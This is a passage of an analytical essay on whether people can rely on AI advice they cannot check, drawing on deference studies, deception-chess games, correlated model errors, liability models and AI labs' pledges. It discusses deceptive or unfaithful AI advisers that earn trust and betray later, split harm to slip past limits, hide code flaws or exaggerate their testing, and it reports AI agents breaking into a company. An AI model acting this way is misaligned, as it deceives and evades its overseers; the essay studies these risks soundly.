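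The participants may have acted reasonably, because AI systems are usually right about simple facts and they had little reason to expect a bad one. The experimenters note that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the advice is usually correct. The stakes were also tiny, and every question was about films. The study is good evidence that people don't automatically discount bad advice, but it doesn't show that a ministry would fail to discount it after a clear warning.

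Other experiments found the opposite mistake. For example, people who rated their own financial skill highly rejected sound advice. Together, the studies suggest that people give AI advice partial weight, but that the weight depends too little on how good the advice is. Someone who follows half of all recommendations regardless of quality gains much less than someone who follows the good half.

A ministry could fix in advance how much weight the system's answer gets, so that the system's eloquence can't change it. Its experts would write down their own estimate before anyone sees the answer, and a clerk would then combine the two by a formula. This works for a choice between two policies but not for a complicated plan, because the ministry can't adopt 60 per cent of a plan. The ministry would also need a reason for the weight it chooses.

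The film study also raises a problem for the blanket rule. In the final experiment, the AI's answer appeared on the screen whether or not people had asked for it. When people were not paid for accuracy, the share of questions they declined fell from 35 per cent to 1. If seeing an answer has this effect, officials who read the system's advice and decide to ignore it may still follow it without meaning to. This is another reason for a strict rule to keep the advice from reaching them.

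### Deception Chess

People who have been warned might do better, and two informal chess games give a little evidence about this. *Deception Chess*, written by the organiser of the games, describes the first. A weak player played against a computer with the help of three stronger players, knowing that some of them wanted him to lose. The organiser was the only honest adviser.

The player won. He spent little effort working out who was lying and concentrated on whether each suggested move looked good. He avoided risky positions even when most of his advisers recommended them, and he could tell that he was making better moves than he would have found alone. This is some evidence that judging is easier than producing. But when the game ended, he thought there was a 70 per cent chance that one of the dishonest advisers was the honest one.

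This adviser had planned to earn the player's trust with good advice and betray him later. At move 21 he argued against a queen move that he thought was best, inventing a worry that the queen might get trapped. The worry turned out to be correct, so he accidentally saved the player from a serious mistake that the honest adviser had recommended. The honest adviser also lost trust by proposing a sacrifice that he thought would win easily but that looked like a trap.

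The player in the second game was new to chess and again had one honest adviser and two dishonest ones. With time running out, a dishonest adviser suggested capturing a rook, and the honest one insisted this was a terrible blunder. The player took the rook at once, lost his queen on the next move, and was checkmated twelve moves after the capture. Yet he was better than the first player at spotting liars. He said afterwards that he was sure the adviser who had suggested the capture was lying, and when he learned there was a second liar, he correctly identified that adviser with 90 per cent confidence.

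The player who won did so despite misjudging his advisers, and the player who identified them lost. Similarly, a ministry might know that it can't trust a system and still take its advice in an emergency, or it might trust the wrong system and still benefit from advice.

Two games can't support a much stronger conclusion, because one win in two is statistically compatible with a true winning rate of anywhere from about 1 to 99 per cent. The organiser later said that he never got beyond these two games, so nobody knows how the results would change with longer games or better players. The chess-oracle proposal would use AI players, which could play thousands of games.

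The win in the first game is less impressive because the opponent was weak. The computer gave away pawns for no reason, and its position collapsed before the trusted adviser could spring his trap. He thought he would probably have succeeded if the game had lasted another fifteen moves. The ministry can't expect an opponent's blunders to offset its own mistakes when it is dealing with resistant bacteria.

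The gap in skill was also too small. The organiser roughly estimated the player's rating at 800 to 900 and his advisers' at 1,500 to 1,600. The advisers would have beaten him nearly every time, but they were still amateurs who misjudged important positions. A far stronger dishonest adviser would not have rescued him by mistake. The second player, a beginner, was even further behind his advisers and could follow only a move or two ahead, so they had to argue from general principles. This hurt the honest adviser most, because the player couldn't use the detailed lines of play that would have proved him right. But the beginner's loss is hard to interpret, because he was also short of time and confused about how to read the moves.

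The trusted adviser from the first game thought deceiving people might be one of the last skills in which AI became superhuman. The results from Hackenburg and colleagues make that less likely. AI systems already beat world-champion debaters at changing people's opinions in open discussion, though this is easier than fooling someone who expects lies.

### Harm that the rule does not prevent

The blanket rule lets people rely on advice that passes a check, so it gives no protection when the check is faulty. On 22 September, OpenAI (2026) revised GPT-6 Astra's published results on HealthBench, a set of health evaluations, because it had set up the earlier tests wrongly. A hospital that had chosen the model for its original scores would have relied on numbers that had been checked but were wrong.

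If the ministry's checks catch four-fifths of the system's mistakes, about five of the 120 recommendations it can check each year will be bad and still pass. The rule might even increase that number. Officials may use a recommendation only if it has passed a check, so those who want to use one have a reason to accept a weak check.

The rule replaces the advice it forbids with human judgment, which also causes harm. In the worked example, the experts make eight more mistakes a year than a faithful system would on decisions where nobody can check its advice. The earlier estimate of 300 lives already accounts for those mistakes, but they are easy to overlook because no machine made them.

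Human judgment may not be free of AI influence either. A company that sells the two antibiotics could use an AI system to argue with the ministry's experts by email for a month. Like the participants in the persuasion experiments, the experts might not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The ministry could then follow the blanket rule by ignoring its own system's recommendation, but rely on experts whose views the company's system had already changed.

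## Testing the case for exceptions

People who would refuse AI answers about ethics but follow the recommendation on antibiotics are consistent only if they can state a principle that separates the two cases and accept what it implies for every other case. The principle must identify something that makes advice safer to follow, so "philosophy is special" is not enough. Defenders of exceptions can appeal to the adviser's record, agreement between several advisers, the way people already treat human experts, or how much damage a mistake could do.

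### Track record

An obvious exception would let people rely on an uncheckable answer if the same way of reasoning has a good record on questions whose answers they know. The health ministry's system seems to pass this test, but an AI philosopher seems to fail it. However, Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of advanced AI, has proposed a way to make a good record in other fields count towards philosophy.

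Bentham's Bulldog describes the plan in the guest post for Forethought. Developers would train several superintelligent systems, each with a different "epistemic constitution", a set of general rules for forming beliefs. One system might rely heavily on intuitions about particular cases, while another might prefer simple theories even when they fit the data less well. The developers would score the systems on mathematics, physical science and forecasting. They would then ask the best performers questions whose answers nobody can score, such as which moral theory is right, and trust their answers.

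Shulman discussed some safeguards in a 2024 interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The rules should be few and simple, because an enormous rulebook could contain the answer to every test question. Testers should also train a system to deceive them while it obeys the rules. If it fails and an honest system succeeds under the same rules, the rules protect people even from a dishonest adviser. Shulman mentioned an early experiment in which researchers had GPT-4 try to hide flaws in computer code. Their procedures kept out some of the flaws but not all.

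Shulman would also test the systems on very hard questions, such as forecasting quantum mechanics from only the data available in 1900. The ministry could similarly train a system on nothing later than 1995 and ask it to forecast antibiotic resistance in 2025. A good result would be much better evidence about the thirty-year recommendation than any number of accurate forecasts about next winter. However, history provides few independent tests. Shulman points out that a system corrected on its forecasts of quantum mechanics has already learned part of the answer to whether nuclear weapons are possible. Resistant bacteria cross borders, so the histories of thirty countries would likewise amount to far fewer than thirty independent tests.

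The plan also assumes that good methods transfer from questions people can score to questions they can't. Bentham's Bulldog admits that they may not. Science may mostly require finding simple theories that fit the data, while ethics may require starting from the right intuitions. Suppose two systems are equally good at physics, but only one treats it as obvious that a vast population with lives barely worth living is worse than a small, very happy one. People couldn't tell from their physics scores which one to believe. The AI research agents that combined good engineering with poor judgment are limited evidence of the same problem.

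Bentham's Bulldog replies that the plan gets about as close to the right answers as anyone can. In the comments at Forethought, a reader objected that people who know how philosophy differs from science could adjust for this, for example by asking whether a system's basic philosophical norms are plausible in their own right. The author conceded that the tests should include philosophical questions whose answers people are already confident about. But then somebody has to decide which answers are right. Shulman recalls the scholars whom monarchs paid to defend the divine right of kings. If those scholars had set the test, a system that rejected divine right would have failed it.

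Shulman's own claim is more modest. He thinks there is good reason to expect well-tested reasoning rules to do better on hard questions than people do now, and probably a lot better. That could be enough, because an honest system is worth following if it does better than people would, even if it is sometimes wrong.

Honesty is the harder problem, because an honest adviser can have the same record as one that tells the truth only when someone will score the answer. Developers who reward a system for correct answers in mathematics and agreeable answers in ethics may well get a system that behaves that way, even if it has no intent to deceive. The ministry can hide which forecasts it will score, but nobody can disguise a question about population ethics as one with a known answer. Shulman's test with a deceptive system has the same limit, because testers need to know the truth to tell that the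 deception failed.

Bentham's Bulldog also suggests training philosophical skill directly. Human philosophers would grade AI systems on how well they reason, and developers would use the grades to produce better systems, which would then grade the next generation, and so on. The graders would reward skill rather than agreement with their own views, although a sufficiently absurd conclusion would still count against the reasoning. The plan works as long as each generation can recognise philosophy somewhat better than its own. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this is usually possible, because it is easier to see that Derek Parfit, a leading moral philosopher, was doing very good philosophy than to do it at his level.

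One reader at Forethought thought it was not at all obvious that each generation of AI would choose successors that reason better. Even if this is usually true, the chance of a mistake grows with each generation. Suppose each generation has a 90 per cent chance of choosing successors that reason better, rather than ones that are merely more convincing. After ten generations, the chance that every choice was right is about 35 per cent, and if one was wrong, the people at the start of the chain could not tell which.

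Philosophical skill might also fail to settle which moral view is right. Bentham's Bulldog considers that an ideal Kantian, who thinks some acts are wrong whatever their results, might reason as well as an ideal utilitarian, who judges acts by the welfare they produce. The ladder could then lead to either view. He hopes that enough philosophical competence reveals moral truth, just as enough competence in biology reveals that evolution is true. But biologists could check their ideas against fossils and living species, and ethics has no similar check.

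His 60 per cent estimate covers only whether AI could in principle find the right moral answers at some point. People who receive a moral answer from a particular system need to know how likely that system is to be one that can. If a plan had a 50 per cent chance of producing such a system, assuming one is possible, the overall chance would be 30 per cent, before allowing for the risk that the system is dishonest.

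People can consistently trust an AI more about antibiotics than about ethics if its record on antibiotic resistance is relevant and its record in other fields transfers poorly to morality. But the same principle supports less trust in its advice on any question unlike those it has been scored on, whether or not the question is philosophical. Such questions include how to deter an enemy who may never attack, as well as population ethics.

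### Agreement between systems

If no single adviser has a relevant record, people might still trust an answer that several advisers reach independently. Bentham's Bulldog suggests training different AI systems and trusting them on the subjects where they converge, since systems that all track the truth should reach the same answers.

This works very well if the systems make their mistakes independently. Suppose three systems each pick the better of two policies 90 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three will be wrong on only one question in a thousand, and when they agree, their answer will be wrong about 0.14 per cent of the time. Now suppose a flaw in their shared training makes all three wrong together on 5 per cent of questions, while each is still right 90 per cent of the time overall. When they agree, their answer will be wrong almost 6 per cent of the time,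 about forty times as often.

Current systems share many mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had AI models judge which of two responses to a prompt was better, and compared their verdicts with trusted answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, all from different companies, were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. But they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always fail on the same questions.

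A standard formula converts this correlation into a number of independent judges. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *r*, they carry as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are therefore worth about 1.4. If the correlation stayed the same, a thousand of them would be worth less than 1.8, so the ministry would gain very little by consulting more systems of the same kind.

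Choosing systems from different companies doesn't seem to help much. Hossain and colleagues found that strong models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between three models from Google. Weaker models made more varied mistakes. Ten judges built from five smaller models were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and adding five of these judges to six strong ones doubled the independent information. But by majority vote, the three most accurate judges did slightly better than the mixed group of eleven.

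Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key, because good judges will all appear wrong wherever the key is wrong. But other researchers have found the same pattern in a different kind of test. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both got a four-option question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on one dataset, compared with the third expected from random choice. More accurate models agreed on their mistakes more often. If that trend continues, superhuman advisers could be even less independent than today's models, though nobody can test this yet.

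*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives even higher correlations, of 0.74 to 0.82, for forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. These figures probably overstate the problem. If two sensible forecasters both give an event a 20 per cent chance and it happens, both have a large error, but neither has necessarily made a mistake. Possible causes of the correlation include overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar designs.

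Combining answers from many models can add little accuracy. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 small and medium-sized models for rough estimates of quantities. Averaging the answers of thirty copies of one model typically reduced the error by only 1.7 per cent, whereas unbiased and independent answers would have reduced it by at least 74 per cent. Thirty answers from different models were worth about 1.65 independent ones. All the models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. Letting models see one another's answers and revise their own cut their disagreement by 93 per cent but left the shared error almost unchanged. So a ministry that let its AI systems confer before reporting would see much more agreement without getting better advice.

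In ethics, the systems all learn from human writing. Bentham's Bulldog counts this as an advantage, because an AI that can't feel pain might still learn from people that pain is bad. But the shared source also weakens his argument from convergence. If ten systems agree that a small happy population is better than a vast miserable one, they may all have absorbed the same human intuition. If so, their agreement adds no evidence beyond what we could get by asking people.

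People could allow for shared errors if they could measure them. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted answers to find out which mistakes the judges share. The ministry could do this with old forecasts. Nobody has a comparable set of answers for contested moral questions, so agreement on those questions is the hardest to interpret.

Agreement between AI systems is stronger evidence when their makers want different answers. Shulman hopes that conservatives and progressives will each sometimes hear things they didn't expect from an AI built by a company they trust. If a system built by a company that sells the two antibiotics also recommended withdrawing them, the ministry could rule out the company's commercial interest as an explanation, but not a mistake in the medical literature that both systems had learned from.

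Disagreement between systems is easier to use than agreement. If two systems give incompatible answers, at least one is wrong, whatever they have in common. The ministry can therefore treat disagreement as a reason to wait, without treating agreement as enough reason to act.

### The parallel with human experts

Most people rely on experts they can't check. A patient usually couldn't tell if a cardiologist's advice was wrong, so the fourth premise of the argument about philosophy seems to rule out taking that advice too. Anyone who finds this absurd has to explain why it would be irrational to defer in the same way to an AI with a better record.

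The philosopher Linda Zagzebski thinks that an authority's judgment should replace a person's own reasons rather than be added to them. Her view is a form of preemptionism, and its main support is a track-record argument. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions a patient is right 60 per cent of the time and her doctor 90 per cent, and that their mistakes are independent. She will be right 90 per cent of the time if she always follows the doctor, but only 84 per cent if she overrules him at random in one disagreement out of five.

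Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, rejects applying this view to AI. An authority may have missed something a layperson knows, and people are especially likely to assume that an AI with an impressive record has already considered it. People inside a corrupt community can find it hard to question its authorities. An AI makes this worse because it doesn't show the hesitation or the breaches of professional standards that can reveal a bad human expert. A doctor who drops her own reasoning for an unexplained diagnosis may end up with no reasons for it that she understands.

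Lange instead defends a "total evidence" view, in which people add the AI's answer, as a strong reason, to the reasons they already have. The arithmetic fits this view too, because in this case a patient who weighs both opinions properly still follows the doctor every time and keeps the 90 per cent accuracy. But she should be about 93 per cent confident in the doctor's answer when she agrees with it and only 86 per cent confident when she doesn't. She can therefore use her own opinion to judge when a second opinion would be most useful.

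Lange argues that people should defer to an AI that has proved itself superior in a field, but should withhold or reconsider that deference if any of four conditions holds.

1. The question lies outside the field in which people have validated the system. The ministry has graded forecasts about coming winters, so it would have to show that they are relevant to a forecast thirty years ahead.
2. Evidence suggests that the system is systematically biased or keeps making the same mistake. For example, a log might show that it had repeatedly exaggerated how much testing it had done.
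3. A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees. The ministry's experts don't qualify if their record is clearly worse, but a second system with an equally good record would.
4. The person has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider. An official might know from a confidential meeting that the only factory making a replacement antibiotic is about to close.

An official who knows about the factory can tell the system and ask again, so new evidence may end deference only briefly. When people can't check superhuman advice, looking for disagreement among authorities or evidence of bias may also protect them less than it seems to. Systems that share their training may make the same mistake, and a system that has behaved well in order to betray people later will have no suspicious record.

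The exception therefore depends mostly on whether people have validated the system in the relevant field. Nobody has done this for population ethics, so under Lange's conditions people can reject AI moral advice while following an AI's advice on next winter's infections. The same condition counts against the thirty-year antibiotic recommendation, and against most military strategy, unless the system has done well in something like the test with data from before 1995. For uncheckable advice, this exception is largely the track-record exception with some useful precautions. Lange also thinks few current AI systems easily meet his standard, which requires continuing checks on reliability as well as sustained accuracy. Narrow medical imaging systems that have passed rigorous clinical trials come closest.

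*Credible LLMs* (2025), a set of slides on AI advisers, argues that AI requires a total evidence view, whether or not human experts do, because only that view secures meaningful human control. Control may be worth having, but it is a different kind of reason from accuracy. If people get more answers wrong to stay in control, they should count the extra errors as a drawback.

A more basic difference between human experts and AI is responsibility. *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (Koskinen, 2023) starts from the fact that scientists depend on colleagues whose work they lack the expertise to check. On the widely held view that Koskinen describes, this is acceptable because those colleagues are accountable for their work. They document their methods, other experts review them, and a scientist who commits fraud has betrayed people who trusted her. Scientists may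 also rely on an instrument they don't understand, as long as somebody trustworthy understands it and takes responsibility for it. There may be no such person for an opaque AI system.

Koskinen concludes that philosophers lack a satisfactory account of such reliance, but this doesn't show that scientists should stop using AI. A government might close part of the gap by making developers liable for bad advice and requiring them to keep logs, much as it regulates hospitals. But liability only works if somebody eventually discovers the mistake, which is also true for human experts. An epidemiologist whose thirty-year forecast fails may have retired by the time anyone knows, and a philosopher who is wrong about population ethics may never lose an excellent reputation. The parallel with trusted human experts therefore gives the weakest support for an exception on the questions where people most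 want one, partly because human experts are less accountable there too.

Pritchard (2026) argues in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, published in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, that people cannot gain knowledge just by trusting current generative AI, even where it is usually right. Pritchard distinguishes reliability, a high probability of success, from safety, which means that failure could not easily happen. A parachute that opens 99 per cent of the time but nearly jams at every jump is reliable but unsafe. Similarly, someone who concludes from the long odds that a lottery ticket has lost doesn't know that it has, but would know if they read the result in a respected newspaper.

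Pritchard thinks AI answers are like the parachute. A system can invent a source and then withdraw it as soon as a user objects, which he takes as a sign that it was never concerned with the truth. Reducing hallucinations wouldn't fully answer his objection, since a rare failure can still be one that could easily happen. He allows that people can learn from AI if they have independent support for its answers, and that future systems might be trustworthy. For today's systems, his view is close to the blanket rule and doesn't treat philosophy as a special case.

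But the ministry needs to make a good decision, which doesn't always require knowledge. A person who doesn't know that a lottery ticket has lost is still right not to pay £100 for it. The parachute example is persuasive largely because a failed parachute kills. An umbrella that nearly jammed every time and failed once in a hundred uses would still be worth carrying.

### Limits by stakes

The umbrella example suggests an exception based on the harm a mistake could do, whatever the subject. People could rely on uncheckable advice where that harm would be limited and refuse it where it could be disastrous.

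Suppose a government receives 1,000 pieces of advice it cannot check, each 90 per cent likely to be good. A good piece does 1 unit of good. A bad one does 2 units of harm, except that ten of the pieces would each do 1,000 units of harm if they were bad. The average value of an ordinary piece is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 units, and that of one of the ten dangerous pieces is 0.9 − 100 = −99.1 units.

| Policy | 990 ordinary pieces | 10 dangerous pieces | Total |
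|---|---|---|---|
| Follow everything | 693 | −991 | −298 |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse only the dangerous ten | 693 | 0 | 693 |

In this illustration, the blanket rule is better than following all the advice but much worse than refusing only the dangerous 1 per cent. The exception also agrees with the break-even formula, which requires 67 per cent confidence for ordinary advice and 99.9 per cent for dangerous advice.

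The result depends on finding the dangerous pieces. Each one that the government mistakes for ordinary advice reduces the gain by 99.1 on average, so missing seven of the ten loses 694 and erases the whole gain. Refusing too much does far less harm. The government would still gain 630 if it had to refuse 100 pieces to be sure of catching all ten, and 490 if it had to refuse 300. A government that isn't sure how to sort its advice should therefore err toward refusing too much.

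However, people shouldn't refuse advice just because the subject is important. If each of the ten dangerous pieces were worth 1,000 when good, following one would gain 800 on average, and refusing all ten would give up 8,000. The antibiotic decision may be similar. On the invented figures used earlier, withdrawal would save nine times as many lives if the system is right as it would lose if the system is wrong, so refusing the advice could be more dangerous than following it. A sensible limit depends on how bad the worst outcome is compared with the benefit, and on whether people could recover from that outcome.

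People can usually tell for themselves whether a policy is easy to reverse, how many people it affects, and whether it gives the AI system more power. But if they don't understand a plan, they may not know what it would do if it went wrong. If they ask the system which of its recommendations are dangerous, they can't check that answer either, and a hostile system would describe its most harmful proposal as routine.

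A hostile system could also avoid the limit by dividing the harm into small pieces. It might recommend twelve minor changes to how hospitals buy drugs, each easy to reverse, that together leave the country dependent on one factory. An official who reviewed the changes separately would approve them all. The limit therefore has to apply to the combined effect of the advice, which is harder to judge than any single change.

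In the illustration, the government's risk depends on why each piece of advice has a 10 per cent chance of being bad. If the adviser is honest and its mistakes are independent, about 99 of the 990 ordinary pieces will be bad, and the government will almost certainly gain between 600 and 800. But the 10 per cent could instead be the chance that the adviser is unfaithful and all its advice is bad. The average gain is still 693, but the losses all occur together, so the government has a 90 per cent chance of gaining 990 and a 10 per cent chance of losing 1,980.

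The difference is much larger if the government follows the dangerous advice as well. With independent mistakes, the chance that all ten dangerous pieces of advice are bad is one in ten billion. With one possibly unfaithful adviser, the chance is one in ten, and the government would then lose 11,980. A country might survive one disaster and learn from it, but not ten at once.

Independent mistakes also give people time to learn, because the first few failures show roughly how many more to expect. But an unfaithful adviser can give good advice until the government depends on it heavily. In the earlier example, the ministry makes 80 decisions a year on uncheckable advice and takes nine years to learn how each one turned out. By the time it could judge the first year's advice, it would have acted on about 720 such recommendations. To protect itself, the ministry would have to keep each decision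 small and also limit how many depend at one time on the same adviser, or on others that might fail for the same reason.

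## Finding out whether the rule survives competition

A government that follows the blanket rule may have a rival that *defects*, meaning it relies on uncheckable advice to gain an advantage over those that follow the rule. People often object that defection would make the rule collapse. If it did, the rule could be good but need enforcement, or it could be bad and the defectors right to break it.

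### Two firms

Suppose two rival firms can each follow an AI system's advice on rewriting their software, but neither can check the advice. A firm that follows it gains 5. But both firms use the same payment network, and a hidden flaw in either firm's software could bring that network down. Each firm that follows the advice therefore also does an expected harm of 3 to itself and 3 to its rival. These figures are invented. The table gives firm A's result first and firm B's second.

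| | B refuses | B follows |
|---|---|---|
| A refuses | 0, 0 | −3, 2 |
| A follows | 2, −3 | −1, −1 |

A firm that follows the advice alone gets 5 − 3 = 2, and its rival loses 3. If both follow it, each suffers the harm twice and gets 5 − 3 − 3 = −1. Whatever its rival does, a firm is better off by 2 if it follows the advice. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both firms follow the advice and each loses 1, although neither would have lost anything if both had refused.

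If the harm falls from 3 to 1, a firm that follows the advice alone gets 4 and its rival loses 1. If both follow it, each gets 3. The blanket rule is then a mistake, because it leaves each firm with 3 less.

In both cases, an outsider would see each firm abandon the rule as soon as it could. This competitive pressure shows that the rule needs enforcement if the harm is 3, but is a reason to drop the rule if the harm is 1. So "our competitors will do it anyway" doesn't count for or against the rule until somebody has estimated the harm.

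If there are two firms and each gains 5 by following the advice, the rule is a mistake when each firm that follows it does less than 2.5 of harm to every firm, itself included. The rule needs enforcement if that harm is between 2.5 and 5. Above 5 it needs none, because a firm that followed the advice would lose more than it gained. With more firms, enforcement becomes necessary at lower levels of harm. If ten firms share the payment network and each firm that follows the advice does a harm of 1 to every firm, each gains 5 and loses 10 when all of them follow it.

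Firms can also misjudge the harm. Suppose the harm is really 6, so that even a purely self-interested firm should not follow the advice, but each of ten firms has a 10 per cent chance of underestimating the harm and going ahead. The chance that at least one firm goes ahead is 65 per cent.

Competition can also push people towards ignoring good advice. If the health ministry withdraws the two antibiotics, its own patients suffer this winter, while neighbouring countries share the benefit of slower resistance. Each country would therefore prefer the others to withdraw the drugs first. The blanket rule would easily survive this kind of competition, even if the advice was right and every country would gain if they all followed it.

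Firms that compete for many years might keep to the rule without a regulator if each threatens to start following the advice once it catches the other doing so. Suppose the harm is 3 again, and that a firm values next year's profit at nine-tenths of this year's. A defector gains 2 a year until its rival notices, then loses 1 a year for good. Defecting is profitable overall only if the rival takes at least four years to notice. The ministry in the earlier illustration needed nine years to see how its policies had turned out, so rivals who waited for results would catch each other much too late for the threat to deter them.

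### Why defection is hard to see

The blanket rule still lets people test an AI system's ideas, so a log of a firm asking the system about a merger doesn't prove that the firm broke the rule. A manager could break it by reading the system's recommendation, asking her staff for a memo that supports it, and signing the memo. She might not realize she had done so, since people in the film experiment who merely saw an AI's answer almost stopped admitting that they didn't know.

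Written work used to be some evidence that a person had thought about a question. In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) argues that a polished academic paper once signalled months of effort, and that reviewers treated clear prose as a sign of clear thought. AI now produces competent prose on demand, so he proposes that reviewers mostly ignore the writing. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) describes a "push button" review, in which a Claude model rated papers by relevance and summarised the best in three pages. The review looked competent at first, but only someone who knew the field could spot its faults, and fixing them required reading the papers. An inspector reading the firm's merger memo would usually lack the knowledge and the time to do this.

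Outsiders also depend on what an organisation chooses to tell them. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, said of AI developers that "we can't trust them completely to tell us about the safety of models" (Gioino, 2026, *We can't trust them completely*). Investigators may struggle even when they have the records. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators used AI tools to go through the agents' records, and Chan called those tools "super, super unreliable".

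A government could make the rule easier to enforce by forbidding firms to consult superhuman systems at all, because access to a system leaves records. But the firms would also lose the suggestions they could have tested.

### A company that outran its reviewers

People can also approve work without checking it, even when they could have. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year. Output was measured by the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

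The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. AI may not have caused the whole increase, because developers chose when to start using it. He and colleagues compared each developer with coworkers in the same month and estimated that AI had multiplied output by about 1.5.

Human reviewers could not keep up. The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Throughout, human reviewers approved roughly half of all pull requests without commenting. As the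 total grew, the typical reviewer gave about twice as many of these approvals a month but still commented on only about three pull requests a month.

Together, those figures imply that for every 100 pull requests before the change, 11 had no human review. Afterwards there were 310, of which about 99 had none. Someone may still have read the code before approving it silently, because a careful reviewer may have nothing to add, but the company's records don't show which silent approvals were careful.

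Reviewers were still checking the AI's work. Among pull requests by the same developer in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely to get a human review as the rest, and they received about 9 per cent more human comments. The problem was the total volume of work, and by the end about 90 per cent of it carried the AI label.

The revert rate, which is the share of code changes that undid an earlier change, stayed flat or fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-labelled change with a bug fix within two weeks than with a new feature. This is decent evidence against a sudden rise in obvious faults. The human reviews the company lost may never have caught much.

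However, revert rates miss unnoticed faults and code that will be hard to maintain. The AI-labelled share rose fastest after November 2025, so much of the AI-labelled code was less than six months old when the study ended. Revert rates would also fail to reveal rare disasters. If one change in 10,000 contained a flaw that could ruin the company, the 196,212 changes would include about 20 such flaws, and the revert rate would barely move even if developers found and reverted them all.

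This company had unlimited AI budgets and a public target, so the pressure on its reviewers was probably stronger than usual. But it wasn't competing under a blanket rule, and its staff had nothing to gain from hiding what they did. A firm that had promised to check everything would have a reason to make silent approvals look like careful ones.

### Who pays for unchecked work

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect the same squeeze across the whole economy. In their model, the cost of automating a task keeps falling, while the cost of checking the result stays tied to human time and experience. AI spread first in chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds. As AI takes on longer and riskier tasks, human checking becomes the scarce input, and the gap between what machines can do and what people can afford to check widens.

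Skipping the check then becomes "privately rational", because the firm that skips it keeps the gains while others bear part of the risk. In the two-firm illustration, that part is the 3 the rival loses when a firm skips the check. Catalini and colleagues also think the supply of human checkers will shrink, because firms that automate junior work stop training future senior experts, and today's experts turn their knowledge into data that trains their replacements. Checking AI with AI gives false confidence if the systems share blind spots, as current models seem to.

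Their argument is a theoretical model, so it explains why the pressure exists but doesn't measure how strong it is. They credit ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok with "scalable execution" on the paper and themselves with verification, which readers have to take on trust.

One proposed remedy is liability, which would make firms pay for the harm they do to others. In the two-firm illustration, a firm that had to compensate its rival would get 5 − 3 − 3 = −1 from following the advice, so it would refuse. If the harm were 1, the firm would get 3 and follow the advice. Liability therefore leads to the right decision in both cases, and a regulator doesn't have to know which case applies.

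This works only if courts can trace enough of the harm to the firm that caused it. If they managed it half the time, a defector in the first case would expect to pay 1.5 and still come out 0.5 ahead. To deter the defector, courts would have to succeed more than two-thirds of the time or award damages larger than the harm. Even that would not deter a firm from risking a disaster that cost more than the firm was worth.

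### How AI developers' restraint has fared

The closest available test of the rule is AI developers' record of trying to restrain themselves under competition. The test is imperfect because most of their promises are about building and releasing models rather than following advice. But rivals are more likely to notice a large training run, which takes months and a data centre, than to notice whose judgment a company's managers relied on. So if promises about training are hard to keep, promises about advice should be even harder to keep.

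In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if its models became more capable before it had the safeguards they required. It dropped that promise in February 2026, although GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that it did not weaken any existing safeguards. Anthropic argued that if one company paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). An executive told TIME that one-sided promises made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead" (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

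Competition was one reason, and another, Anthropic (2026) explained, was that its pre-set danger levels had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that more powerful models were available before they ended. So the old policy was in trouble partly because nobody could check in time whether a model had reached a danger level. Anthropic now publishes safety goals and grades its own progress, but the goals are not binding.

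In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes companies and countries as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" AI development. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace, but did not ask for a slowdown itself. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the labs' position as a prisoner's dilemma, as in the first two-firm case.

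In September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a partial answer to the detection problem. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed the company to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that they could check whether it kept its promises. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. As next steps, he proposed common limits among companies in democratic countries, then an agreement with authoritarian governments.

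Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators the same access, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk also agreed with Amodei, but said research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public.

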